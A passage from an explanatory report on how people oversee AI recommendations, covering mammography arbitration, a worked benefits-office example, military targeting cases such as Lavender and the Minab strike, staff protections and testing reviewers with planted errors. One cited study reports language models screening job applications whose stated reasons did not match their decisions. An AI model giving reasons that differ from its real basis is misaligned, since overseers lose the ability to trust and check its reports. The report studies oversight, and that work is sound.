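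The arbiters in the 36 cases therefore had good grounds to reject the evidence, even though the women had cancer. A recall might still have led to a diagnosis, but only if further tests had looked beyond the marked area. The 24 clearly marked cancers are better evidence of a failure in arbitration. Earlier mammograms may have contributed to that failure, because an arbiter who saw no change since the last screening could have dismissed a slow-growing cancer. These mammograms were available for 75 per cent of the 93 women but only about half of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm, and the AI did not analyse them.

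In Google's account of the research, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) conclude from the 93 cases that more work is needed on experts' trust in AI and on explaining its results. The 36 misplaced marks suggest that the AI also needs to become more accurate, since trusting those marks more would have led doctors to the wrong part of the breast.

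The arbiters also prevented much unnecessary testing. The AI favoured recall for 3,124 women without cancer, and the arbiters overruled it in 2,307 of those cases. About 93 per cent of arbitrated cases involved women without cancer, so arbiters who rejected every recall would have been right that often while finding no cancers. An organisation should therefore not judge its arbiters by overall accuracy alone.

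A Swedish trial provides stronger evidence that arbiters hold AI to a stricter standard. In *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, Murphy reports the trial's results for 54,991 women. The panel of arbiters recalled 14.2 per cent of the women whose mammograms only a radiologist had flagged, compared with 4.6 per cent of those whose mammograms only the AI had flagged. Yet 22 per cent of the women recalled because of the AI had cancer, against 3.4 per cent of those recalled because of a radiologist.

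That contrast exaggerates the AI's advantage, because a panel that accepts only the most convincing AI flags will find cancer in a larger share of the women it recalls. A fairer comparison counts recalls and cancers per flag. For every 1,000 mammograms flagged only by a radiologist, the panel recalled 142 women and found about five cancers. For every 1,000 flagged only by the AI, it recalled 46 and found about ten. The panel therefore found about twice as many cancers from about a third as many recalls when only the AI had flagged the mammogram, which suggests that it should have recalled more of those women and fewer of the women flagged only by a radiologist.

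### What arbiters see, and whether they know the source

Hiding the source from arbiters so that they treat the AI and the person equally also removes information they can use. Sossavi and colleagues tested this at a hospital in Strasbourg with mammograms from 220 women, who had 95 cancers between them. Four radiologists each reviewed a first reading and could accept, reject or add to it. The study randomly assigned whether that reading came from the AI or another radiologist, and whether the reviewer knew which.

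Reviewers who knew the source of the first reading corrected 19.1 per cent of the first reader's errors, compared with 13.6 per cent for reviewers who did not know it. With other factors held constant, including whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI. Much of this difference came from reviewers rejecting the AI's false alarms.

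The reviewers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, but none that a radiologist had marked. They knew the source in seven of those cases and not in the other six, so knowing the source does not seem to have caused the dismissals. The numbers are too small to be conclusive. The setting was also artificial, since nearly 40 per cent of the women had cancer and the reviewers had no earlier mammograms to consult. The reviewers were second readers with the final say, rather than arbiters between two opinions. One of the researchers worked for the AI's maker.

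Arbiters can get much of the benefit of both approaches by working in stages. In the benefits office, the arbiter could read the claimant's documents and write down a provisional decision before learning what the officer and the model concluded. She would then see both views, their reasons and their sources, and how often each had been right in similar disputes. If she changed her mind, she would record why. The office could later compare her provisional and final decisions to see whether seeing the sources made her more accurate.

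If the arbiter stayed blind to the other two judgments until the end, arbitration would be a simple majority vote. Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, simulated this with 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye. When the AI and one specialist disagreed, they used a second specialist's independent judgment. A majority vote is easy to run, but it cannot take account of a good reason that only one of the three has noticed.

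### Who arbitrates, and what happens in a tie

Baek and colleagues, two of whom worked for the AI's maker, also found that results can depend on which two specialists take part. The specialists mostly agreed about diabetic eye disease, so changing the pair made little difference. They disagreed more about age-related macular degeneration, which damages central vision. For that disease, the workflow caught between 84 and 95 per cent of the diseased images, depending on the pair.

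Their simulated arbiters were much better at removing the AI's false alarms than at correcting its misses. For every disease and pair of specialists, the arbiters removed at least 64 per cent of the false alarms but corrected no more than 54 per cent of the misses. An arbiter sees a case the AI missed only if the other reader has spotted the disease.

An organisation must also decide how many arbiters each case needs. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,889 women in north-east Scotland. The AI flagged for recall 1,345 women whom the usual readings had cleared. Human arbiters reviewed those cases and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Arbiters had already cleared four of those 11 before the AI's flag prompted another review.

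The researchers combined these live results with a simulation in which the AI also acted as second reader when it agreed with the first reader that no recall was needed. The combined arrangement would reduce human readings by 31 per cent with one arbiter, 25 per cent with two and 19 per cent with three. Ordinary double reading takes 21,778 readings for the same number of women, and each additional arbiter for the extra cases adds 1,345 readings, or about 6 per cent. The office can do the same calculation for its own disputes before committing to a panel.

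Arbiters finished 63 per cent of the reviews within 30 seconds, so an arbitration may take much less time than five readings, which is what other studies assume. But they recalled only seven of those 848 women, and three of the seven had cancer. The researchers do not yet have three years of follow-up, so nobody knows how many of the other 841 the arbiters were wrong to dismiss.

Managers can also reduce disputes by raising the AI's threshold for an alarm, but this leads to more missed cases. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* adds that services should consider their own readers when choosing a threshold, since mammogram readers in England disagree more on some cases, such as women's first screenings, than on others. A threshold that suits cautious readers may send arbiters too many cases at a centre where readers recall few women.

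An organisation with two arbiters needs a rule for ties. Warren and colleagues asked their pairs for a consensus and describe no tie-break. Consensus may work when colleagues have time to talk, though the more senior one may get her way. Suppose two arbiters in the benefits office are each right in 75 per cent of disputes and decide independently. They would both be right in 56 per cent of disputes, both be wrong in 6 per cent, and disagree in 38 per cent. About 82 of 220 disputes would therefore end in a tie, so the tie-break would matter almost as much as the choice of arbiters.

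A majority of three such arbiters would be right in 84 per cent of disputes, or about 21 more of the 220 than one arbiter alone. If all three read every disputed file at £20 a reading, each additional correct decision would cost over £400, which is more than the £380 cost of an average error in these disputes. If the third reads a file only when the other two disagree, the decisions are the same and each additional correct one costs about £290. The gain would be smaller if the arbiters tended to make the same mistakes.

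If nobody is available to break a tie, the organisation should take the cautious action by default and state this rule in advance. For the benefits office, the cautious action is to pay the claim.

### Procedures for a targeting cell

The Cove proposes several procedures that military units could use when an AI system recommends a strike. It offers them as "exemplars only" and reports no trials. They are incomplete as rules for settling disagreements, though each would be easy to extend.

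The "second pair of eyes" rule requires another authority to approve certain strikes, such as those with a high risk of civilian harm or those that a partner's system recommended. The unit would set the threshold, the second person's rank and the maximum delay. But the article does not specify who prevails if that person and the commander disagree. If a junior officer objects with forty seconds left, the commander could treat her objection as only advice. The unit could fix this by requiring both people to agree to a strike, with a separate rule for when holding fire would put lives at risk. The second person should also have a source of information other than the partner's feed.

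The legal officer's script has a similar gap, because the article leaves each unit to specify the script's authority. The first question is whether the unit's own verification, independent of the AI, shows that the target is lawful. Another is whether Australian rules of engagement permit the strike, whatever standard the partner's tool reflects. These questions would expose the disagreements that matter most, and if the answer to either is no, the unit's procedure should require the commander to stop. The final question, about what the lawyer would ask with ten more seconds, is more useful for training than for deciding, because nobody will have the extra time.

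Another proposal would flag recommendations from models that were recently updated or whose training data is of unknown origin. The flag would change only the paperwork and the threshold for a later review. It would not stop the strike or make anyone responsible for resolving the doubt.

The review would follow a strike and record the model, its stated confidence and the evidence people used to verify the target. Commanders could learn from it whether they were right to overrule an objection. However, the proposal covers only strikes, so a unit that followed it literally would not learn whether its commander or lawyer was rejecting too many sound recommendations. The unit should also review a sample of disputes that ended without a strike, including those where the second authority used up the available time.

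### Internal disputes and appeals

An arbiter helps the benefits office decide what to tell the claimant. An appeal starts when the claimant challenges that decision, perhaps with evidence that nobody in the office had. The office needs both because they catch different errors.

In the example with shared errors, the officer and the model both get the same 50 claims wrong each month, and an arbiter never sees these claims because the two agree. If 60 per cent of the claims are valid, the office wrongly refuses 30 people and wrongly pays 20. If one in five of the people refused appeals, the panel will see six of the refusals. The office will find the other 24, and the 20 wrongful payments that no claimant has reason to contest, only if it also audits claims on which the officer and the model agreed.

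The office should keep the two procedures separate. An arbiter who sided with the model should not sit on the appeals panel, and her ruling should not count as evidence against a claimant who had no chance to answer it. But the panel should see the record of the dispute. If the officer wrote that she would have paid the claim because the employer had closed, her note may be the strongest evidence in the claimant's favour. Sharing the note would also give the claimant something specific to argue.

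A slow internal dispute can also prevent an appeal, because the claimant has no decision to challenge until the arbiter decides. The office should set the arbiter a deadline of, say, five working days. If she misses it, the office should pay the claim provisionally until she decides.

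## Giving people the time, authority and protection the roles need

A clearly defined role can still fail because the person who holds it is short of time, risks too much by disagreeing, or has lost the skill to judge. The benefits office has given its arbiter five working days to settle a dispute, but she also needs enough free hours within those days to read the file. The officers likewise need enough time to examine the hundreds of claims a month that their rules require them to.

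### Counting the hours

Suppose an officer needs ten minutes to read a claim alongside the recommendation, and another thirty to work through a disagreement and write down her reasons. In a month with a thousand claims and 220 disagreements, the reading takes 167 hours and the disagreements take 110, about 277 hours in total. A full-time officer works about 140. If the office has only one officer and she spends thirty minutes on every disagreement, she has 30 hours left for reading, or 1.8 minutes a claim.

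In practice she would not find 220 disagreements at that speed. If she lets half of them pass, she saves 55 hours and can spend about five minutes on each claim. Her manager will then see a cleared queue and few disputes, just as he would with an excellent model and enough staff.

The office's existing rules reduce the work. Officers may leave 472 low-risk approvals unread, which removes about 82 disputes, and the office pays another 39 disputed claims immediately. But officers have to decide the 200 self-employed claims from the file, and ten minutes is too short for that. The earlier assumption that one officer can study 200 files a month implies 42 minutes for each.

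| Arrangement, each row adding to the one above | Reading, hours | Disagreements, hours | Total, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers read every claim for ten minutes | 166.7 | 110.0 | 276.7 |
| They leave 472 approvals unread | 88.0 | 69.0 | 157.0 |
| The office pays 39 disputed claims immediately | 88.0 | 49.5 | 137.5 |
| They spend 42 minutes on each self-employed claim | 194.7 | 49.5 | 244.2 |

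The fourth row is closer to what the rules demand than the third, which a manager under pressure will like because one officer can just cover it. In the fourth, two officers would have about 36 hours a month to spare between them, but annual leave would use up roughly all of that, and the arbiter's time is extra. The reading times are assumptions, so the office should test them by giving officers closed files with known errors and measuring how many they find in ten, twenty and forty minutes.

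### Twenty seconds per target

The most famous allegation of hurried review concerns Lavender, a system that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The IDF and its accusers agree that analysts used it. The IDF (2024) describes it as a database that cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. Under IDF procedures, an analyst may not identify someone as a target solely because he is in the database. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

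+972 Magazine published a very different account in April 2024, based on anonymous Israeli sources. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) summarises it in a review of what is publicly known. Lavender reportedly scored Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Intelligence staff checked samples of the list for two weeks, then stopped when the samples suggested that it was 90 per cent accurate. They then reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name, to make sure the target was male.

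The evidence for the 20-second figure is narrow. The extract in Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024) attributes it to one source, who was describing their own practice. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* supports the general complaint, but not the figure, with a source quoted by Middle East Eye a year earlier who called human review of every AI-generated target "not feasible at all".

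Both accounts could be partly true, since the IDF mostly describes what its procedures require and the sources describe what they did. The IDF calls the media's central claims false but doesn't say how long reviews took or how many analysts did them. Without those figures, the scale of the campaign proves little. By the IDF's own count, it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. Reviewing that many would take about nine people working eight-hour shifts at ten minutes per target, or about 38 people at 42 minutes per target. An intelligence service could find that many analysts, but nobody outside this one knows whether it did.

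If the sources are right, what the check covered was a bigger problem than how long it took. A list that is 90 per cent accurate contains about 100 wrong names in every 1,000. Confirming that a target is male would not catch any man the system had marked by mistake, even if the officer took an hour over it. The staff would also have relied on a validation result instead of checking individual outputs, though each error could kill someone. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that there has been no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in use.

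### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The United States used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and proposes and ranks targets. At the time, Maven ran Anthropic's Claude model.

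An essay in War on the Rocks divides 24 hours by 1,000 strikes to get roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision. The arithmetic is correct, but this would be the time available only if one person decided every target in turn. Ten teams working in parallel would have had over fourteen minutes for each. Much of the work may also have happened before the war began. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that former military officials think a fixed site like the Minab compound probably came from a target list compiled over decades. Reviewers would normally have checked it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. The 86 seconds therefore measures the pace of the campaign, and nobody has published how long anyone spent on this target.

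The Pentagon has not published its inquiry either, so the fullest accounts come from officials who described its findings to Bloomberg. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026), the site had once belonged to a military compound, and the targeting database still listed it as one. An intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system not connected to that database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports the same finding, citing the Los Angeles Times.

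In Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the officials also blamed the order for an overwhelming first assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets, and the military's cuts to the staff who worked on protecting civilians. They said some personnel relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Some users were therefore relying on a check that the supplier did not regard as its job. Someone responsible for validating the whole chain, from the satellite image to the commander's screen, would have had to ask which of them was right.

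How much the AI contributed remains disputed. Albergotti's sources blame the people who compiled the target list, and suggest that software comparing old and new satellite images could have caught the mistake. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site, and retired general David Petraeus's belief that a person made the final decision. These accounts are compatible, because a person may have approved a machine's recommendation that rested on another person's outdated record.

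More time alone might not have saved the school. Albergotti points out that a reviewer who had the old classification and no earlier images to compare would have had little reason to doubt it. The reviewer could have looked at the same entry for an hour without learning more. But the school had its own website, which an internet search might have found in two minutes. When an organisation budgets time for a check, it should include time to consult a source the system did not use.

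The strike came up again at a hearing on 16 September 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, part of the US House of Representatives. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The five witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university ethics centre, and none was listed as speaking for the Pentagon or Palantir. Their testimony is informed argument about what approval requires, but it does not establish how long reviewers had in February. A week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials, concerned that the department had put adopting AI ahead of governing it (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In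 Military Operations*).

Software could supply some of the missing scrutiny. The War on the Rocks essay proposes an AI critic that would test every recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria, and Hindustan Times reports that Palantir has since built tools to recheck the intelligence behind a target. The essay acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves. An AI critic would also have to check sources beyond the targeting database, because one that relied on the database alone would have passed the school as a naval facility.

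### When disagreeing is expensive

An employee with enough time to question a model may still follow it if she would be penalised for departing from it. The best-documented allegation of this concerns UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need rehabilitation after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the tool's estimates, down from 3 per cent the year before. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

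Such a target would leave employees little freedom. Suppose an employee oversees 50 patients, each with an estimated stay of 20 days. One per cent of their 1,000 days is ten days, so she could give two patients an extra five days each. If a third also needed longer, another patient would have to go home earlier than estimated.

UnitedHealth replied that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It said the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. That may accurately describe the formal process, but it doesn't address the allegation about the target, because staff could still lose their jobs for ignoring a tool that company policy calls advisory.

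Patients' families sued in a federal court in Minnesota the same month. They allege that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal their denials, and that more than 90 per cent of appealed denials are reversed. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the other 9,980 would go unchallenged. The reversal rate is worrying, but it can't be used as the tool's error rate, because patients with the strongest cases may be the most likely to appeal. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. He did not rule on whether the allegations are true.

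A performance target can have the same effect without mentioning the model. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that one of +972's sources on Gospel, an Israeli system that proposes buildings as targets, said "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". In the benefits office, a disputed claim takes 40 minutes and an undisputed one takes ten. If the manager judges officers by how many claims they clear, an officer who disagrees with the model falls three claims behind each time. The office could remove that penalty by counting a disputed claim as four.

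Hospital nurses can face personal consequences for overriding an AI system. In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal described a cancer nurse in California whose patient had set off an AI-based sepsis alert. She believed the alert was wrong, because the patient's leukaemia could explain the blood result that triggered it. She could override it with a doctor's approval, but said she faced discipline if she was wrong. She followed the protocol and drew blood, which carried some risk of infection for the patient.

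The newspaper also reported a survey of 1,042 nurses by their union, National Nurses United. About a quarter said that an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they thought were against their patients' interests. Of those nurses, 17 per cent could override it themselves, 34 per cent needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31 per cent could not override it at all. The union campaigns on this issue, and nurses with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, so the proportions are weak evidence about hospitals in general. But they show that the power to override can vary widely among people with the same job title.

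Overriding is not a good sign in itself. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. When clinicians override nearly every alert, the hospital probably has too many trivial ones, and protecting the clinicians who override them will not fix that.

Most law gives people the power to override AI outputs but does not protect them when they use it. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not stop an employer from giving overseers lower performance ratings for departing from an output. The Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it, but an officer who pays a claim against an AI recommendation has not reported a breach, so those protections do not apply.

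The EU's 2024 directive on platform work requires companies such as delivery and ride-hailing apps to have enough staff to oversee automated decisions about their workers. These staff must have the authority to override such decisions, and the directive protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It does not apply to hospitals or benefits offices, but a union or an employer there could copy its wording into a contract.

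Such a clause has to cover overrides that turn out to be wrong. In the earlier figures, an officer who disagrees with the model about self-employed claimants is right 51 times and wrong 21 times. If her manager criticises her for the 21 and never hears about the 51, she will learn to agree with the model, and the office will lose 51 correct decisions to avoid 21 mistakes. The clause could still exclude carelessness by protecting only overrides for which she wrote down a reason at the time, based on the file or on something she had been told.

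### Skill that fades with use of the tool

Someone with time and protection also has to be able to tell when the machine is wrong. A 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues suggests that doctors can lose some of that ability within months. It covered four centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancer, during colonoscopies. The centres used the AI for some patients and not others, so the researchers could compare doctors' unaided performance before and after they had become used to the AI.

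In the three months before doctors started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a lack of training does not easily explain the drop.

Other explanations are possible, because nobody randomly assigned patients to the two periods or to the AI. The doctors were also busier. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, 734 of them with AI, against 795 in the first, and tired doctors may find fewer adenomas with or without AI. Even with the AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it arrived. This hints that a change in the patients or the workload contributed, along with any loss of skill. The study is a good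 reason to measure skill, but it doesn't provide enough evidence to predict how fast skill fades in other work.

The benefits office can guard against the risk with little extra work. Officers already decide the 200 self-employed claims from the file, so recording each decision before opening the recommendation would add no reading time. This would give them no practice on other claims, so the office should have them decide a few of those the same way each month.

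### How far AI allows a smaller staff

Managers often buy AI to employ fewer people. In military headquarters, the case for doing so rests partly on a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base, described in a War on the Rocks article on headquarters staffing. An AI system and human planners each built courses of action, which are alternative plans for a mission. The AI system finished in under a minute, and 97 per cent of its plans were viable, meaning they could work given constraints such as fuel and the forces available. The human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable.

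According to the article, the comparison is limited because it tested a single vendor's system over two weeks, and the vendor had cleaned the data and translated the narrative material before the software started. The minute therefore excludes this preparation, which a wartime headquarters might have no time to do. A viable plan may also be a bad one, since the measure covers only whether a plan can work, not whether its risks are worth taking. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

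The article argues that headquarters should use AI to shrink the part of the staff that produces information, but keep the people with the expertise to challenge it. Smaller command posts are easier to move and hide, so cutting staff has a real military benefit. But officers may trust polished plans they did not build and cannot easily check, and an enemy could exploit that trust by feeding the system decoys and false signals. A staff that has stopped planning by hand may also be helpless when the network fails.

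The Nellis result complicates this argument. Human planners produced viable plans less than half the time, so they might not be able to find the 3 per cent of the machine's plans that would fail. However, checking a plan is a different task from building one under time pressure. The article reports that experienced operators caught hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some of the machine's options unworkable, but nobody has published how many they missed.

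Silver, Sick and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare and Organizational Design*, argue for reorganising American military staffs around AI and moving decisions to lower levels where possible. They cite a study in which AI raised trained users' performance by 43 per cent among those previously below average and 17 per cent among those above it. Untrained users did worse when they applied the tool to tasks beyond its abilities. Silver and colleagues deliberately leave aside trust, transparency and vulnerability to adversaries, so their article can support reorganising staffs but not any particular number of cuts.

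The Minab case gives some support for sparing the challengers from staff cuts, since the officials who described the inquiry listed cuts to civilian-protection staff among the causes. It also shows that challengers can be hard to identify, because the person who noticed in 2019 that the site had changed was an intelligence analyst, whose job was to produce information. A headquarters that cut such posts first might lose the people who see the raw images and keep senior officers who see only the system's output. It would also lose the junior work in which future experts learn to recognize a wrong plan. The War on the Rocks article proposes testing the smaller design in one headquarters first. That trial could include planting errors in the plans and comparing how many each kind of staff finds.

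### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where responsibility falls on a person who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and in Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its builders.

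One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led operators to think it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close. Investigators and the press at first put much of the blame on the operators, who had made mistakes while working from a misleading panel.

The idea needs a test, or everyone who makes a mistake with a machine could claim its protection. A reasonable test is whether the person could have prevented the harm with the time, information and power she had. The lawyers in the English cases about invented citations could have looked up each case in a free database before filing, so the judges were right to hold them responsible.

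The California nurse's case is the closest fit among these. She thought the alert was wrong but could not override it alone, and she expected to be disciplined if she overrode it and was mistaken. If the blood test had harmed her patient, the procedure would have been recorded under her name.

The naviHealth staff only partly fit the idea of a crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for something they had little control over. On the families' account, the staff had little freedom to depart from the estimates, but the lawsuit is against the companies, so the blame has gone to the organisation said to have set the target. The officers who approve Lavender's targets could fit better, because the IDF's procedures hold the analyst, the approving officer and the commander responsible. If an officer really had 20 seconds per name, he would answer for a judgment he had no time to form. But there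 is no public record of the army punishing such an officer for an error of Lavender's.

Elish's pattern, in which blaming an operator can protect a machine, doesn't fit Minab well either. Albergotti reports that critics blamed the AI in the first days. His sources then blamed the analysts who compile target lists, and a UN fact-finding mission has since found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed a war crime. Blaming the AI can protect people, and here it would have drawn attention away from whoever ordered an assault so large that it left too little time for checking. If the Pentagon disciplines only the person who approved the strike, the case will fit Elish's pattern much better.

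### What the post description has to contain

An organisation can prevent much of this by listing a role's conditions alongside its duties in the post description. For the benefits office, where two officers share the work, the entries could read as follows.

| Subject | Entry for a benefits officer |
|---|---|
| Decisions | Decides the self-employed claims and other recommended refusals; sends the listed kinds of dispute to the arbiter |
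| Workload | Up to 100 self-employed claims and 164 other refusals a month |
| Work above that limit | Waits, unless the head of claims decides in writing which outputs may go unchecked |
| Information | Original letters and payslips, the model's version and its error rates for each group, and time to telephone a claimant or employer |
| Protection | No discipline or lower appraisal for an override with a written reason, even if it proves wrong; a disputed claim counts as four |
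| Skill | Records a decision on each self-employed claim before opening the recommendation, and decides a few other claims a month without it |
| Responsibility | Answers for the checks she records; the head of claims answers for staffing and for outputs left unchecked |

At the reading times given earlier, this workload takes an officer about 122 of her 140 hours. The limit will come under pressure first, perhaps in a month when one officer is ill or refusals rise from 420 to 500. The head of claims should sign the description as well as the officer, because the head will then have to borrow staff, let claims wait, or sign the decision to leave some unread.

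## Keeping records and testing whether the roles work

The benefits office's job description requires officers to check recommended refusals and protects them when they override the model. The office's managers still have to find out whether the officers catch the model's mistakes and whether their overrides do more good than harm. To do that, they need a record of each case, made at the time, and tests on claims whose correct answers they already know.

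### What the case record should hold

Suppose an officer pays a claim that the model recommended refusing. The record of that case needs seven items.

| Item | Example entry | What the office can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's view before seeing the recommendation | Pay | How accurate she is alone, and whether the model changed her mind |
| Recommendation and model version | Refuse, income above limit, confidence 0.91, version 4 | How often this version errs |
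| Final decision | Pay | Whether she departed from the recommendation |
| Who made it | Officer 2 | Whether she had the right to make it |
| Reason for any override | Employer closed on 14 February, confirmed by telephone | Whether she knew something that the model's data lacked |
| Time spent | 40 minutes | Whether she had time for a real check |
| Outcome | Valid, according to an audit in June | Who was right |

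The first item is often missing because software designed to speed up decisions tends to display the recommendation as soon as the file opens. After that, nobody can reconstruct the officer's unaided view, even from detailed logs of her clicks. Managers may also see the extra entry as duplicate work. The office already collects this entry for self-employed claims.

Suppose an audit of one month's 200 claims finds that the officer's first views were right on 170 claims, but her final decisions were right on only 154. After seeing the model's recommendations, she gave up her own view on 40 claims, including 28 where she had been right. The office therefore made 16 fewer correct decisions than if she had kept her first views. Without a record of those views, a manager would see only that she did better than the model, which alone would have been right on 140 claims, and that she was right on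 23 of the 32 claims where she departed from its recommendation. The manager might then conclude that the officer and the model work well together.

Recording a person's initial judgement may also improve decisions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes rules for overseeing AI in software security, cites research by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on a machine's wrong answers when they had to form their own judgement before seeing them.

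The system should take the officer's identity from her login, not from anything typed into the file. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested language models that screen job applications. Without clear permission rules, about 65 per cent of attempts by unauthorised staff to change a decision succeeded, and better controls cut this to 1 per cent. The models' stated reasons did not always match their decisions. The office should therefore file the model's explanation as part of its output and require the officer to give her own reason.

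*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, which removes the incentive to agree just to avoid paperwork. For each of the 328 recommended refusals of claimants who are not self-employed, the officer could write one line naming the document they compared. At a minute per line, this would take about five hours a month.

An outcome alone doesn't show whether a decision was sound. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff 2026), a study of AI in military command, points out that a failed plan may still have been the best one available, and that a successful plan may rest on a spurious correlation. An auditor at the benefits office should therefore note both whether the decision proved right and whether the evidence supported it at the time. When the decision is about whether a claimant made a reasonable effort to find work, she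 may be able to judge only whether the evidence supported it.

### How each measure can mislead

Suppose two offices each decide 1,000 claims, and reviewers in each override 20 recommendations.

| | Excellent model, attentive reviewers | Weaker model, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 18 | 10 |
| Sound recommendations overridden | 2 | 10 |
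| Agreement rate | 98% | 98% |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Share of overrides that proved right | 90% | 50% |
| Share of wrong recommendations caught | 90% | 10% |
| Wrong decisions remaining | 4 | 100 |

A manager who knew only the agreement or override rate could not tell these offices apart. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) similarly says that a record of an engineer approving a piece of work does not establish that the work is correct.

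*Builder, Defender, Breaker* goes further and treats a reviewer who never overrides a machine with a known error rate as not reviewing at all. This is unfair to a reviewer who has seen few cases. If 2 per cent of recommendations are wrong, an officer who has seen 20 has about a two-in-three chance of having seen no errors. But if the benefits office's officers overrode none of the 328 refusals, about 24 of which are wrong, the manager could safely conclude that they were not checking the refusals.

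The share of overrides that proved right is more informative, but an officer can raise it by overriding only obvious mistakes. If the inattentive reviewers had overridden only the ten wrong recommendations they noticed, they would have scored 100 per cent and still missed 90 errors. The selective-labels problem affects this figure too, because some wrongful refusals never come to light.

The share of wrong recommendations that an officer catches is closest to what the office wants to know. But an officer could catch 100 per cent by overriding every recommendation, so a manager should also check how many sound recommendations the officer overrode.

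The time a reviewer spends on each case is useful mainly for spotting checks that were too short to be real. A long time doesn't prove careful reading, since the file may have been left open over lunch, and a reasonable average can include files the reviewer only glanced at alongside others read at length.

To calculate the catch rate on real claims, the office has to find the errors its officers missed. It could audit a sample of agreements, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends. Suppose officers agree with 300 refusals, and an audit of 100 finds four mistakes. Allowing for chance, there could be about 5 to 30 mistakes in the full 300. At £20 a file, the audit would cost £2,000 and produce only this rough estimate. Planting known errors measures the catch rate more cheaply, but auditing agreements is still worthwhile because it can reveal kinds of mistake that nobody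 expected.

### Planted errors

Airports have long used this method. Real bombs and guns rarely appear in baggage, so a system called threat image projection adds pictures of them to X-ray images of passengers' bags. The screener must respond as she would to a real threat.

The EU's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) set detailed rules for testing screeners with planted images, and these were still part of UK law in January 2023. The screener must get no warning, and a message reveals the planted image only afterwards. The system must store each screener's results for at least 12 months. A named administrator manages the system, and the authorities monitor whether the images are realistic, relevant and up to date.

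*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88 per cent of planted threat images. Earlier studies found rates of about 80 and 90 per cent. But screeners may do better on planted images than on real threats if the images look artificial. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of the images, and their ratings suggested that 34 per cent contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65 per cent of the images with threats added to loose items in a tray and 8 per cent of those with threats added to bags.

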